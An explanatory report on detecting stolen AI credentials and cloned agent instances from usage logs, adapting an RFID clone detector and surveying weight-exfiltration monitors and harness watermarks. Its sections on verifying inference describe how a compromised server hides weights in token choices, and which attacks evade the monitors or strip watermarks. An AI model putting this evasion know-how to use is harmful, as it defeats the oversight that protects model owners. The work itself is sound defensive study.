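# Detecting cloned AI models and stolen credentials from usage logs

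## Credentials, usage logs and the detection problem

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft run AI models on their own servers and sell access to them over the internet. A customer's software calls a hosted model through an API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one program can send to another). Each request includes a credential, which is an API key, a session token or a service account that lets whoever holds it call the model. The service keeps a usage log, which records the time, credential, source, model and volume of each call.

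A thief who copies a credential can call the model on the owner's account. Someone can also copy an instance, meaning one running copy of a model or of an agent built on it, and run this unauthorised copy, called a clone, under the original's identity. In both cases, the usage log records two parties' calls under one identity. The detection problem is to notice this from the log. One candidate method fits a probabilistic model to past legitimate access and raises an alarm at entries that are improbable under it. Researchers developed the method to detect cloned radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags in supply chains, and nobody appears to have published a test of the full method on AI usage logs.

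### From credential check to log entry

Suppose a company uses a model to summarise a support ticket. Its server sends the text to the provider in a request that starts with the line "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the key. OpenAI's *API Overview* gives this format and also allows a short-lived access token in place of the key.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider handles a request. The back end validates the credential, finds the account behind it, and checks the account's permissions and remaining quota. If these checks pass, it sends the prompt to the model, returns the output whole or as a stream, and records the usage against the account. In a chat application, the user signs in first, and the service issues a session cookie or token that the application sends with every later request. A program with a developer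 key skips the sign-in. OpenAI also gives each request a unique ID and counts its usage towards an organisation and a project.

The first check is the weak point. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for this kind of credential, defines a bearer token as one that any party who possesses it can use in the same way as any other possessor. The holder does not have to prove possession of a separate cryptographic key, so the server accepts any request with a valid token, even if the token was copied.

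Passwords and second factors don't help here, because they protect the sign-in and the thief never signs in. The identity-management company Okta examined data that criminals had collected from 5,871 infected computers and released for free in August 2026, and found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked. Some owners set further limits, for example by restricting the network addresses from which a key works or capping its spending. Without such limits, or when the thief stays within them, the owner's calls and the thief's differ only in how each uses the key. Once somebody notices the theft, the owner can stop it quickly by revoking the key, which at OpenAI takes effect within a few seconds.

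### What the log contains

Providers give their customers very different logs. Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, offers an invocation log with the full text of prompts and responses (AWS, *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*) and a general audit trail of requests (AWS, *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*). For Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Graeber's *Artificial authentication* reproduces sample entries from October 2024, both from the default log and from a gateway that customers can put in front of the model. OpenAI's own customers can query the totals listed in OpenAI's *Usage*.

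| Log | Caller | Source address | Client software | Volume | Prompt text | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock invocation log | name of user or role | absent | absent | token counts | present | AWS |
| CloudTrail | user name and access key ID | present | present | token counts, for streamed calls | absent | AWS |
| Azure default log | user ID, blank for API keys | last part masked | absent | length of request and response | absent | Graeber |
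| Azure gateway log | subscription ID | present | optional | size of request and response | optional | Graeber |
| OpenAI usage totals | key, user or project | absent | absent | totals per time period | absent | OpenAI |

(Tokens, in the volume column, are the word fragments in which models count text. They have nothing to do with access tokens.)

A detector needs a record of which credential made a call, when, and from where. CloudTrail records all of this but not the prompt, which is in the invocation log. That log omits the source of the call and identifies the user or role but not the key, so calls made with two keys of one user would look alike. An operator who needs all of this information has to join the two logs, presumably on the request ID that both contain. The invocation log is also off until the customer turns it on, and it misses calls made through some of Amazon's other endpoints.

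Azure's default log is worse for this purpose. It records no caller identity for calls made with an API key, so one key's use can't be separated from the rest of the keyed traffic to the same Azure resource. Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models* confirms that the default log omits prompts and outputs and masks the last part of the caller's address. On Google's platform, the way an application authenticates determines how the log records its identity and address, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. OpenAI's usage totals contain no individual calls, so methods that analyze a log entry by entry can't use them.

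Some audit logs cover administration but leave out model calls. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists user actions and configuration changes in the organisation. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes an activity feed that includes events such as log-ins, file uploads and administrative actions, but not prompts or responses.

Providers can probably see more than they share with customers. OpenAI's audit entries have fields for the actor's network address, client software and connection fingerprints (values computed from the way a program opens an encrypted connection). The company could probably record the same details for model calls, though this is a guess.

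Even a log with the right fields needs preparation before anyone fits a model to it. The entries in CloudTrail files are in no particular order, so the analyst has to sort them by time. A streamed call produces a second entry when the stream finishes, with the same user, address and client software as the first. Only the event type distinguishes the two, and an analyst who counts both will count each streamed call twice. If the customer has also switched on what AWS calls data events, the log will contain a copy of each of the two entries.

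Logs also omit some events. OpenAI published an account of one such failure. During a migration in November 2025, its engineers left a setting out of one service, which then dropped audit events, including the creation and deletion of API keys, until a fix on 19 February 2026. OpenAI's alerting missed the fault, and a customer reported it. The company rebuilt part of the record from other data but permanently lost the details of who had acted and from which address. The dropped events were administrative, so the incident gives a reason to expect that some entries for model calls also go missing, but it does not show how often.

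### Two users on one key

An access trace is the time-ordered set of log entries for one credential or instance. In an invented example, the key belongs to a company whose server in Frankfurt summarises support tickets every fifteen minutes.

| Entry | Time | Source | Client software | Model | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Frankfurt | Python library | small | 1,900 |
| 2 | 09:15 | Frankfurt | Python library | small | 2,100 |
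| 3 | 09:22 | Singapore | command-line tool | large | 40 |
| 4 | 09:30 | Frankfurt | Python library | small | 2,000 |
| 5 | 09:31 | Singapore | command-line tool | large | 11,800 |
| 6 | 09:45 | Frankfurt | Python library | small | 1,800 |
| 7 | 09:52 | Frankfurt | Python library | large | 9,400 |
| 8 | 10:15 | Frankfurt | Python library | small | 2,000 |

Entries 3 and 5 look suspicious. Entry 3 comes from a new place, through new software, and sends a tiny prompt to a different model, as if someone were testing whether the key works. Entry 5 is stranger because it arrives from Singapore one minute after a call from Frankfurt, and nobody can travel that fast. But the company may have a colleague or a second server in Singapore, in which case both entries are innocent.

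Entry 4 looks like the ordinary job when read alone, but it comes from Frankfurt only eight minutes after entry 3 came from Singapore. The method therefore uses the transition probability, which is the probability that a legitimate user's next log entry is the one observed, given the entries before it. Entry 7 has the expected city and software and differs from the ordinary job only in the model, the prompt size and the unusual minute. An engineer may be trying out the larger model. There is no entry at 10:00, either because the job didn't run or because the log lost the call.

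In this example, the thief made calls 3, 5 and 7. They sent call 7 through a rented server in Frankfurt, with the client name copied from the victim's software.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate and threshold

A detector turns each entry into a suspicion score, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed value, the alarm threshold. The hit rate is the share of misuse events that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate events that raise one. With $S$ for the score and $\tau$ for the threshold,

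$$H(\tau)=P(S\ge\tau\mid\text{misuse}),\qquad F(\tau)=P(S\ge\tau\mid\text{legitimate}).$$

Suppose that some detector gives the eight entries above the scores 1, 1, 7, 6, 9, 5, 4 and 2. Three entries are misuse and five are legitimate, and the threshold decides how many of each raise an alarm:

| Alarm threshold | Misuse entries flagged (of 3) | Legitimate entries flagged (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
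| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |

The operator can catch entry 7, where the thief imitated the owner, only by accepting false alarms on entries 4 and 6, which are the owner's. Lowering the threshold never reduces the hit rate $H$ or the false-alarm rate $F$. Plotting $H$ against $F$ for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector that scores entries at random has a curve along the diagonal, where $H=F$. A good detector has a curve that climbs steeply at the left, because it gets many hits before the false alarms begin. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed theft does compared with a false alarm.

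The alarms on entries 4 and 6 count as false because the owner made those calls, but both entries score highly only because a second user is active in between. These alarms would still help an operator who only wants to know whether somebody else has the key. A hit or false-alarm figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it counts entries or credentials.

A low false alarm rate can still overwhelm the person who reads the alarms. If a key receives 10,000 legitimate calls a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces ten false alarms daily. If a thief makes 20 calls in one day and the detector flags half of them, that day's log contains ten true alarms mixed with ten false ones. On days without theft, every alarm is false. A thief who makes more calls is easier to detect. Even if the detector flags each stolen call with a probability of only 5%, a thief who makes 60 calls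 sets off at least one alarm with probability $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the calls as independent, whereas a thief whose first call looks legitimate will probably make a second that does too.

### The detection argument

The case for reading theft or cloning off a usage log rests on five premises.

1. Exclusivity: one identity has one legitimate user or instance at a time.
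2. Continued activity: the genuine user goes on appearing in the log after the theft or copying.
3. Regularity: legitimate use follows patterns stable enough to learn from past logs.
4. Separability: misuse produces entries that legitimate use rarely produces.
5. Ignorable gaps: whether an entry is missing does not depend on whether it recorded misuse.

If all five hold, an entry that is improbable under the model of legitimate use is evidence that a second, unauthorised user is active under the same identity. How strong the evidence is follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

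$$\frac{P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{entry})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{entry})}=\frac{P(\text{misuse})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{P(\text{entry}\mid\text{misuse})}{P(\text{entry}\mid\text{legitimate})}.$$

All the probabilities here are conditional on the earlier entries in the trace, so the denominator of the last fraction is the transition probability. A low transition probability is not enough to show misuse, because every exact combination of time, place and prompt length is improbable. An entry is evidence of misuse only if it is more probable under misuse than under legitimate use. If one call in a thousand is misuse and an entry is 200 times as probable under misuse as under legitimate use, the odds of misuse are about 200 to 1,000, a probability of about 17%. That is high enough to justify asking the owner about the call, but it would be rash to revoke a key that a running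 business depends on without asking.

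## Which copies of a model appear in usage logs

Detection from usage logs works only if the second user's calls reach the owner's log, which depends on what the copier took. "Copying a model" can mean copying an agent along with its credentials, duplicating a licensed model on a customer's hardware, stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), or training a new model on the old one's answers.

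### What the owner's log would contain

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task. It also needs a harness, which is the system prompt and tool code around the model, and usually some stored memory and a set of credentials. Someone who copies the harness, memory and credentials still doesn't have the model's weights, which stay on the provider's servers, so the copied agent has to call the hosted model. As long as it uses the copied credentials, those calls appear in the owner's log under the original identity. The same is true of its calls to any other logged service, such as a mail server.

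Such a clone may be harder to spot than the thief in the support-ticket example, who used different software and sent different prompts. A clone runs the same software as the original and behaves the same way, so each entry may look ordinary, and the main evidence is that there are too many entries. If the copier substitutes their own credentials, the clone's calls go to the copier's account and do not appear in the owner's log.

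Some developers license a model to customers who run it on their own machines. The developer sees only what the installation reports back, such as a daily count of calls with a licence number. If a customer duplicates the installation and both copies report, the developer receives two streams under one licence and can analyze them as a coarse access trace. A customer who wants to hide the duplicate will block its reports. The entries are then missing because of the misuse, so the analysis cannot treat the gaps as ignorable.

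*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the events that client software sent with the events that the analytics system received, since a discrepancy may point to loss or tampering. The paper addresses false performance data that misleads an agent, but the comparison could also expose an installation that suppresses some of its reports, if the installation keeps a count that the customer can't alter. It would not expose a copy that never reports.

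Hardware can make a duplicate harder to pass off as the original. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, calls for AI chips with an identity key built in at manufacture. The chip uses protected keys to prove to a remote party which chip it is and what firmware it runs. The draft covers chips in a company's own secured facilities. If a licence required the same proof, a copy on another machine couldn't report as the original, but it could still run without reporting.

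Whoever holds a model's stolen weights can run the copy on their own servers without a credential, and running it there adds no entries to the owner's usage log. Genuine customers' traces continue as before, so no analysis of that log will reveal the theft.

Training a copy on a model's answers leaves more evidence in the usage log. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker queries the target model and trains a substitute on the answers, often using earlier answers to choose more informative queries. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the copier sends about 50,000 legal scenarios to a legal-advice agent. The log contains all of these queries but nothing from the substitute, which runs elsewhere. If the copier opened and paid for the account, the credential has only one user, so any sign of the copying has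 to come from the queries themselves.

| Copy | Entries in the owner's usage log | Can a search for a second user find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its credentials | calls by original and copy under one identity | yes, in principle |
| Licensed model on a customer's hardware | whatever the copy reports | only if it reports |
| Stolen weights | none from the copy | no |
| New model trained on the old one's answers | the queries, but no calls to the new model | no |

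Trace analysis therefore covers copied agents and some licensed duplicates. An owner worried about stolen weights needs other evidence, most of which is available only during the theft.

### Registry events and outbound transfers

Companies keep their weights in a model registry, from which their servers download them. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking there for downloads much larger than routine requests for a model's description, and for privileged access followed by a similarly large transfer to outside storage. Their position paper gives no detection rates. Large downloads are normal whenever a company starts a new server, so the transfer to outside storage is probably stronger evidence of theft. If the thief used an employee's stolen credential, the registry's access log would contain two users under one identity, and the method for usage logs might work on it.

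A cap on outbound data limits what a thief can take even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if a datacenter lets out only 10 GB, a thief can't get out more than that by any route. Compression lets a thief fit more of the model under the cap, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on data leaving the systems that hold the weights, with traffic monitoring as an additional layer. They note that the cap only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

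A company that sells access to its model can't cut off outside traffic the way an isolated network does, because it has to send answers to customers. A thief who controls the server can hide the model's weights in those answers.

### Checking answers against the model

To hide data in an answer, the compromised server picks between plausible next tokens: one choice stands for 0 and another for 1. The text still reads normally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, exploit the fact that a model's random choices aren't really random. The server derives them from a number called the seed. In one common sampling method, the next token is

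$$Y^*=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{l_i}{T}+g_i\right),$$

where $l_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is a setting that controls how varied the text is, and $g_i$ is a number computed from the seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token an honest server should have sent.

In one design, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs the model on a random sample of the logged answers and compares the tokens. One pass over a finished answer gives the model's scores at every position, so the server doesn't have to generate the text again.

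Honest servers don't match perfectly either. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and in about 2% of positions they leave the next token undetermined. The checker therefore accepts every token that an honest server could plausibly have sent. If $A_t$ is the set of acceptable tokens at position $t$, an attacker who always stays within it can send at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

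bits. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries at most one bit. This limit holds for any encoding the attacker might invent, which is the main attraction of the approach.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the checker on four open-weight models with 500 prompts from real chat logs. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information that an attacker could hide to below 0.5%. If a model were 1 TB and outgoing traffic were about 1 TB per day, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The result assumes that the attacker can't alter the log, predict which answers the checker will sample, or get data out by another route.

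The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of $10^{-2}$, but its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ per cent. If these are rates per token, 500-token answers would average five false alarms per answer at the first rate and one per twenty answers at the second. Either rate is too high for a busy service that treats each flagged token as an incident.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token labeled dangerous by the classifier from Rinberg and colleagues. Nearly every honest stream of 250 answers set off the alarm, while the simpler of their two attacks never did. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine token scores, so this result is evidence against one alarm rule, not against the limit on hidden information.

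The replacement adds up weak evidence across answers. It looks for mismatches at positions where the correct token had a clear lead, since rounding errors rarely change those. A running evidence value starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(A-q).$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, $q$ is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and $\lambda\ge 0$ is a weight that the monitor chooses using only earlier answers. Honest traffic can't increase the value on average. The monitor averages seven of these values, one for each definition of a clear lead, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The probability that honest traffic ever triggers an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Half of that 1% allows for a bad estimate of $q$. If the kind of prompts or the serving software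 changes, the guarantee no longer holds and the operator has to estimate $q$ again.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 resampled streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It never raised an alarm on honest traffic. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied and honest mismatches are common. The monitor still detected this on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but it missed every stream on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.0304 bits per token.

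At that last rate, leaking 1 TB of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, which makes the theft impractical. But leaking an API key with 256 random bits would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. This kind of monitoring can therefore protect the weights and still miss a stolen credential, which would then have to be detected from the usage log.

### Marks in copied agent harnesses

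A copier may want only the harness, the software around the model. A packaging error exposed the 512,000-line harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and copies spread within hours. Someone who runs a leaked harness under a new name with their own API key never uses the owner's credentials, so the owner has to look for evidence in how the copy behaves.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, tested whether a hidden mark can identify a copied harness. They assumed that the copier has a language model rewrite the harness repeatedly and keeps the versions that score better. The agent in the test played a text game about finding household objects, and its harness contained a table of the likeliest places for each of 61 kinds of object. Where several places were about equally likely, a secret key set their order. With one key, the agent looks for an apple on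 the side table, then in the fridge, then on the dining table. The order makes no measurable difference to the agent's success, but deleting the whole table lowers the agent's performance somewhat.

To check a suspect agent, the owner gives it games as an ordinary customer would and records where it searches. The owner then compares how well the searches fit the secret key and 199 other keys, and claims a match if the secret key's fit is in the top 1%. This test found the mark in 62 of 76 copies whose marked file a language model had rewritten. Whether the mark survived depended heavily on the model. In one rewriting program, it survived in 34 of 35 copies rewritten by Qwen3.6 but in none of the six by gpt-oss-120b, which tended to replace the table with a note saying the table was unchanged.

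False claims were rare. Programs that had never contained the marked table matched in 1 of 1,400 cases, and other owners' keys matched in 5 of 1,243. Harnesses built independently from the same public data matched in 35 of 6,268 tests. With 100,000 comparison keys and a stricter threshold, none of these harnesses matched, and the owner lost no true detections.

However, the mark is easy to remove on purpose. A copier who knows the scheme can reshuffle the near-ties with no measurable drawback. A copier who doesn't know it may still remove the mark by asking for more general code, which did so in 75–100% of Qwen3.6's rewrites. The positive results also come from a single game. To check for the mark, the owner must already suspect a particular product and play at least 40 games with it. The mark also can't distinguish a clone from the original, since both carry it. The usage log is a better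 place to look for a copy that still uses the owner's credentials.

### An agent restored from backup

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a backup saves its configuration, memory and credentials every night at 02:00. At 11:00 the operator loses contact with the agent, assumes it has crashed and restores the backup on another server. Only the monitoring connection had failed, so two instances now call the model under the same identity.

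The log looks much as it would after a theft, with calls arriving about twice as often and from two addresses. The restored instance has no record of anything after 02:00, so it may also process the morning's invoices again, with prompts almost identical to those from a few hours earlier. A detector would be right to report a second running instance but wrong to report a theft. The operator authorised the restored instance, so it isn't a clone as defined here. An alarm would therefore count as a false positive in a test for misuse but as a hit in a test for duplicate instances.

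More entries of the same sort won't show which explanation is correct, because they are about equally probable under both. The operator needs the backup system's record, which should show a restore at 11:00 and who started it. The alarm is still useful because two agents with the same memory may pay the same invoice twice.

If the original had really crashed, the log would show a pause, a new address and some repeated work. A thief who stole the backup and started it after the original had stopped could leave the same entries, with no overlap to reveal the theft. If the operator had issued a new credential with the restore, each instance would have its own trace, and neither trace would show a second user, although both agents would still be paying invoices.

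## How a probabilistic model of legitimate access flags a second user

A cheap RFID tag transmits a serial number when scanned, and anyone with a reader can copy that number onto another tag. Lehtonen (2009), in *How to Secure Supply Chains Against Counterfeit Products Using Low-Cost RFID*, a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, looked for a way to detect such copies without paying for better tags. When a counterfeiter puts a copied number on a fake box of medicine, the log records scans of the real and fake boxes under one number, just as it records requests from the owner and the thief under one stolen API key.

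Readers record a box only when it passes them, so the operator doesn't always know where the genuine box is. A scan in Japan would expose a fake if the genuine box were known to be in a Swiss warehouse at that moment. But if the last scan was in Switzerland a week ago, the genuine box may well have reached Japan by now, so Lehtonen's method has to work with probabilities.

### States, routes and waiting times

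The model divides the supply chain into states. Each state is a place with a reader, such as a wholesaler's receiving dock. A company has at most three states, for receiving, internal handling and shipping. When a reader scans a box, the box enters that reader's state and the scan adds one entry to the log. A start state, $S_0$, holds boxes that don't exist yet. End states, such as the hospital pharmacy, have no routes leading out.

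The analyst uses past traces of genuine boxes to estimate a route probability $P_{ij}$ for every pair of states, which is the share of boxes in state $i$ that go to state $j$ next. The analyst also estimates a waiting-time distribution for each state, which describes the time until a box's next entry. Only the production and packaging lines have a route probability above zero from the start state, so a box first scanned at a wholesaler is immediately suspect.

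Written out, the transition probability of an entry is

$$P_{\text{tr}}=P(E_{i+1}\mid E_i,E_{i-1},\dots,E_1).$$

Here $E_i$ is the $i$-th entry in the trace, with location $l_i$ and time $t_i$. Nobody has enough data to estimate this for every possible history, so Lehtonen simplifies it. The first-order Markov assumption keeps only the latest entry:

$$P(E_{i+1}\mid E_i,\dots,E_1)=P(E_{i+1}\mid E_i).$$

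Lehtonen also assumes that the location and the time of the next entry are independent of each other, and that the next location doesn't depend on when the last entry occurred. The transition probability then splits into a location term and a time term:

$$P(E_{i+1}\mid E_i)=P_{l_i,\,l_{i+1}}\times P(\Delta T_{l_i}=t_{i+1}-t_i),$$

where $\Delta T_{l_i}$ is the waiting time in state $l_i$. If 90% of boxes go from the receiving dock to the internal store, and 20% of boxes at the dock wait two days, a scan in the store after two days has a transition probability of $0.9\times0.2=0.18$.

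These assumptions make the model easy to fit, but each one discards information. Suppose two manufacturers ship through the same depot, and one's products always continue north while the other's always continue south. A first-order model predicts the next stop from the depot alone, so it gives each direction a probability of about 50%. It could then fail to flag a clone of a northbound product that appears in the south.

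The assumption that time and location are independent is also doubtful. Lehtonen's own simulator calculates travel times from distance and means of transport, so a box going to a distant customer takes longer to reach its next scan than one going next door. The model also leaves out the time of day, so a scan at three in the morning gets the same probability as one at three in the afternoon if the wait since the last scan is the same. An operator who cares about office hours could split each state into a day version and a night version, but there would be less data for each.

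### The threshold and the Bayes step

The detector accepts an entry as genuine if its transition probability is above a threshold $\varepsilon$ and raises an alarm otherwise. An operator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms can set $\varepsilon$ at the smallest transition probability in the training traces.

Lehtonen never tested the complete formula. He applied the threshold to the location term and the time term separately, as two rival rules, and left open how to combine them. The factorisation suggests multiplying them, but a single threshold on the product would make entries that follow a slow state look suspicious merely because the state is slow. Time is continuous, so the time term is a probability density, and its size depends on how much the waits vary. Waits spread evenly over 10 hours each have a density of 0.1 per hour, while waits spread evenly over 100 hours each have a density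 of 0.01.

To turn a low transition probability into the probability that the entry is genuine, Lehtonen uses Bayes' rule. With $X$ for the transition probability of an entry,

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid X<x)=\frac{P(\text{genuine})\,P(X<x\mid\text{genuine})}{P(X<x)}.$$

The terms on the right have to come from test data in which the analyst knows which entries are from clones. Suppose the data contain 9,980 genuine entries and 20 from clones, and that 8 genuine entries and 12 clone entries fall below 0.01. Then the probability that an entry below 0.01 is genuine is 8/20, or 40%.

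That figure depends on how common clones are in the test data. If they are a hundred times rarer in real use, there are on average only 0.12 clone entries for the same 8 genuine ones, and the probability that an improbable entry is genuine rises to about 98.5%. The figure is also an average over all entries below $x$. An entry just under $x$ is probably less suspicious than the average, and one far below $x$ is probably more suspicious.

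Lehtonen illustrates the result with a short trace. A distribution centre receives a box, a second centre receives a box with the same number eleven days later, and the first centre ships the box the next day. The second centre's entry has a 0.8% probability of being genuine, and the shipment after it has a 99.7% probability. The first-order formula would be unlikely to give 99.7%, because it compares the shipment with the second centre's entry, and a jump back to the first centre is as improbable as the jump away from it. To get 99.7%, the detector would have to set aside the second centre's entry and compare the shipment with the last entry it had accepted.

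Comparing each new entry with the last accepted one seems sensible, but if the owner moves to a new place, the detector rejects the first entry from there, compares the next one with the old place again, and keeps raising alarms until somebody updates the model.

### The simulated medicine supply chain

Lehtonen had no large set of real traces that included clones, so he built a simulator. He modelled it on a pharmaceutical supply chain of nine organisations in Britain and the Netherlands, which runs from three manufacturers through a contract packer, distributors and wholesalers to a hospital pharmacy in London. The chain has 20 read stations, and a product takes about 40 days on average to reach the hospital. The simulator advances in three-hour steps.

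In each run, the three manufacturers each make 500 products a day for a week. These 10,500 products can generate more than 130,000 scans. From day 8 to day 35, eight counterfeits a day enter the supply chain at randomly chosen places other than the manufacturers. Each of these 224 clones carries the number of a randomly chosen genuine product. The run stops after 60 days. Lehtonen averaged the ROC curves of ten runs.

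Lehtonen compared the location rule with the time rule by training the model on 300 traces and setting the readers to catch 99.9%, 99%, 95% or 90% of passing products. The location rule did far better. The time rule raised so many false alarms that he judged it unsuitable, although its ROC curve showed that waiting times carry some information about clones.

The waiting-time model may be part of the reason. Lehtonen gave the same density to every wait between the shortest and the longest in the training data. If boxes wait in a warehouse for anything from one to ten days, a clone that appears on day four looks as normal as the genuine box would. A distribution with a peak might have done better, but he didn't test one in this comparison.

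Even the location rule caught fewer than 30% of clones when Lehtonen allowed no false alarms. In a separate test with 1% of scans missing, a filter that reconstructs lost scans raised the share caught to about 80%. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 130 false alarms in 130,000 scans, compared with at most 224 true alarms.

Lehtonen found a pattern in the location rule's errors, in which it passed the clone and flagged the genuine product. Suppose the wholesaler has received a genuine box and will soon scan it in the internal store. If the clone is scanned in that store first, the rule passes it because that transition has a high probability. When the genuine box arrives, the same reader scans the same number again. This seldom happens with a single box, so the rule flags the genuine one.

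That is one miss and one false alarm if we count entries, but a success if we count identities, because two boxes do share the number. An inspector with both boxes still has to find out which is fake, so Lehtonen recommends checking the product further after every alarm. Responding is easier for the owner of an API key, because replacing the key shuts out the thief no matter whose call set off the alarm.

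Lehtonen's simulation counts only the first entry of each clone, because he assumes the supply chain handles fake and genuine products alike after that. But the two products are usually in different places, so their later scans may still show odd jumps in location, and a detector that checked the whole trace might catch more clones than the hit rates suggest. He also excludes genuine entries that come directly after a clone's entry. This seems inconsistent with his error analysis, which describes false alarms on such entries, so it isn't clear whether the published false alarm rates include them.

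The random choice of entry points matters more, because most random places are wrong for a given box, which makes the clone easy to spot. A counterfeiter with access to the tracking data could pick the right place every time, and the location rule would then miss the clone's first scan.

### The same model for an API key

Lehtonen wrote long before companies sold access to language models, so everything in this part about AI services is inferred from work on tags. Instead of a tag reader's location, a state would combine the network a call comes from, the host (the machine or client software that makes the call), the model, and the endpoint (the address for one kind of request, such as text generation or file upload).

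| Supply chain | AI service |
|---|---|
| serial number of a box | credential or identity of an instance |
| place with a reader | network, host, model and endpoint |
| first scan on the production line | first call after the operator issues the key |
| time between scans | time between calls |
| final scan at the pharmacy | revocation or expiry of the key |

The number of states is a practical problem. Twenty read stations allow 400 transitions, but a customer with 20 networks, 5 hosts, 4 models and 3 endpoints has 1,200 states and 1.44 million possible transitions, most of which will never occur in the training log. The analyst would have to group states, for example by treating all of a company's office networks as one.

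All the boxes in a supply chain travel the same routes, so a model trained on 300 of them can predict what the next one will do. Customers of an AI service don't share a routine, so the model for a key probably has to be trained on that key's own history. If a thief was already using the key during that period, the thief's activity becomes part of what the model counts as normal.

The support-ticket company from the first section can serve as an example. Its server in Frankfurt calls a small model every fifteen minutes, and now suppose that about five times a day it passes a difficult ticket on to a large model. With only three states, three weeks of past log might give these counts, with the route probabilities in brackets:

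| Last call | Next: Frankfurt, small model | Next: Frankfurt, large model | Next: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, small model | 1,888 (0.944) | 110 (0.055) | 2 (0.001) |
| Frankfurt, large model | 110 (0.917) | 10 (0.083) | 0 (0) |
| Elsewhere | 2 (1.000) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The operator sets the threshold at 0.01 and uses the location term alone. At 09:22 the thief tests the key from Singapore, seven minutes after a normal call from Frankfurt. The route from "Frankfurt, small model" to "elsewhere" has a probability of 0.001, so the call raises an alarm. At 09:52 the thief calls the large model through the rented server in Frankfurt. That route has a probability of 0.055, so the call passes.

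In the supply chain, a clone in the expected place still caused an alarm when the genuine box arrived. Here the company's next call causes no alarm, because it goes from the large model back to the small one, which has a probability of 0.917. Most software calls the same model from the same place repeatedly, so a repeated state is normal for an API key, though it is odd for a box of medicine.

Waiting times could help if the analyst fitted a separate range to each pair of states, instead of one range to each state as Lehtonen did. After a call to the small model, the next call may come within two minutes if the ticket is difficult, or after fifteen if it is not. A single range for that state runs from zero to fifteen minutes, which includes the thief's seven-minute wait. With separate ranges, a call to the large model should follow within two minutes, so a seven-minute wait has zero probability.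 The 09:52 call would then raise an alarm, but so would a call from an engineer trying out the large model by hand.

The bottom row of the table is based on only two observations, so its zeros are unreliable. If an employee on a business trip makes two calls in a row from Singapore, the second has a probability of zero. A common remedy is to add one to every count, which raises that probability to 0.2 and lets the second call pass. But this also lets a thief's calls pass after the first one, so a thief who makes 500 calls in a row from Singapore sets off only one alarm.

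Two of the 2,122 transitions in the training log fall below the threshold, a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. Suppose that 60% of stolen calls also fall below it. An alarm is then about 640 times as likely for a stolen call as for a legitimate one. But if one call in 10,000 is stolen, only about 6% of alarms come from stolen calls.

### Few thefts, many false alarms

This problem affects any detector that looks for something rare. In *Deckard*, Mirowski and Hartnett developed an earlier detector that looks for unusual use of building access cards, which may mean a card has changed hands. To test it, they removed sensitive details from a log of card use and added artificial attacks. They concluded that this kind of detection can work on RFID data, but that statistical anomaly detection has clear weaknesses.

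Lehtonen reports that Deckard caught 46.3% of cloned cards at a false alarm rate of 2.5%, and 63.0% at a rate of 3.7%. To compare it with rotating secrets, he imagined 10,000 cards, including 10 clones, with a manual check after every alarm. At the 2.5% rate, Deckard would catch 4.6 clones on average and raise $0.025\times9{,}990\approx250$ false alarms.

For that setting the thesis reports 256 manual checks, close to the 254 calculated from the rates. For the more sensitive setting it reports 75, which must be an error, because a setting with higher hit and false alarm rates can't produce fewer alarms on the same cards. The correct figure is $0.63\times10+0.037\times9{,}990\approx376$. The error makes Deckard look better than it is, since about 8% of alarms would be true with 75 checks, whereas the correct share is 1.7%.

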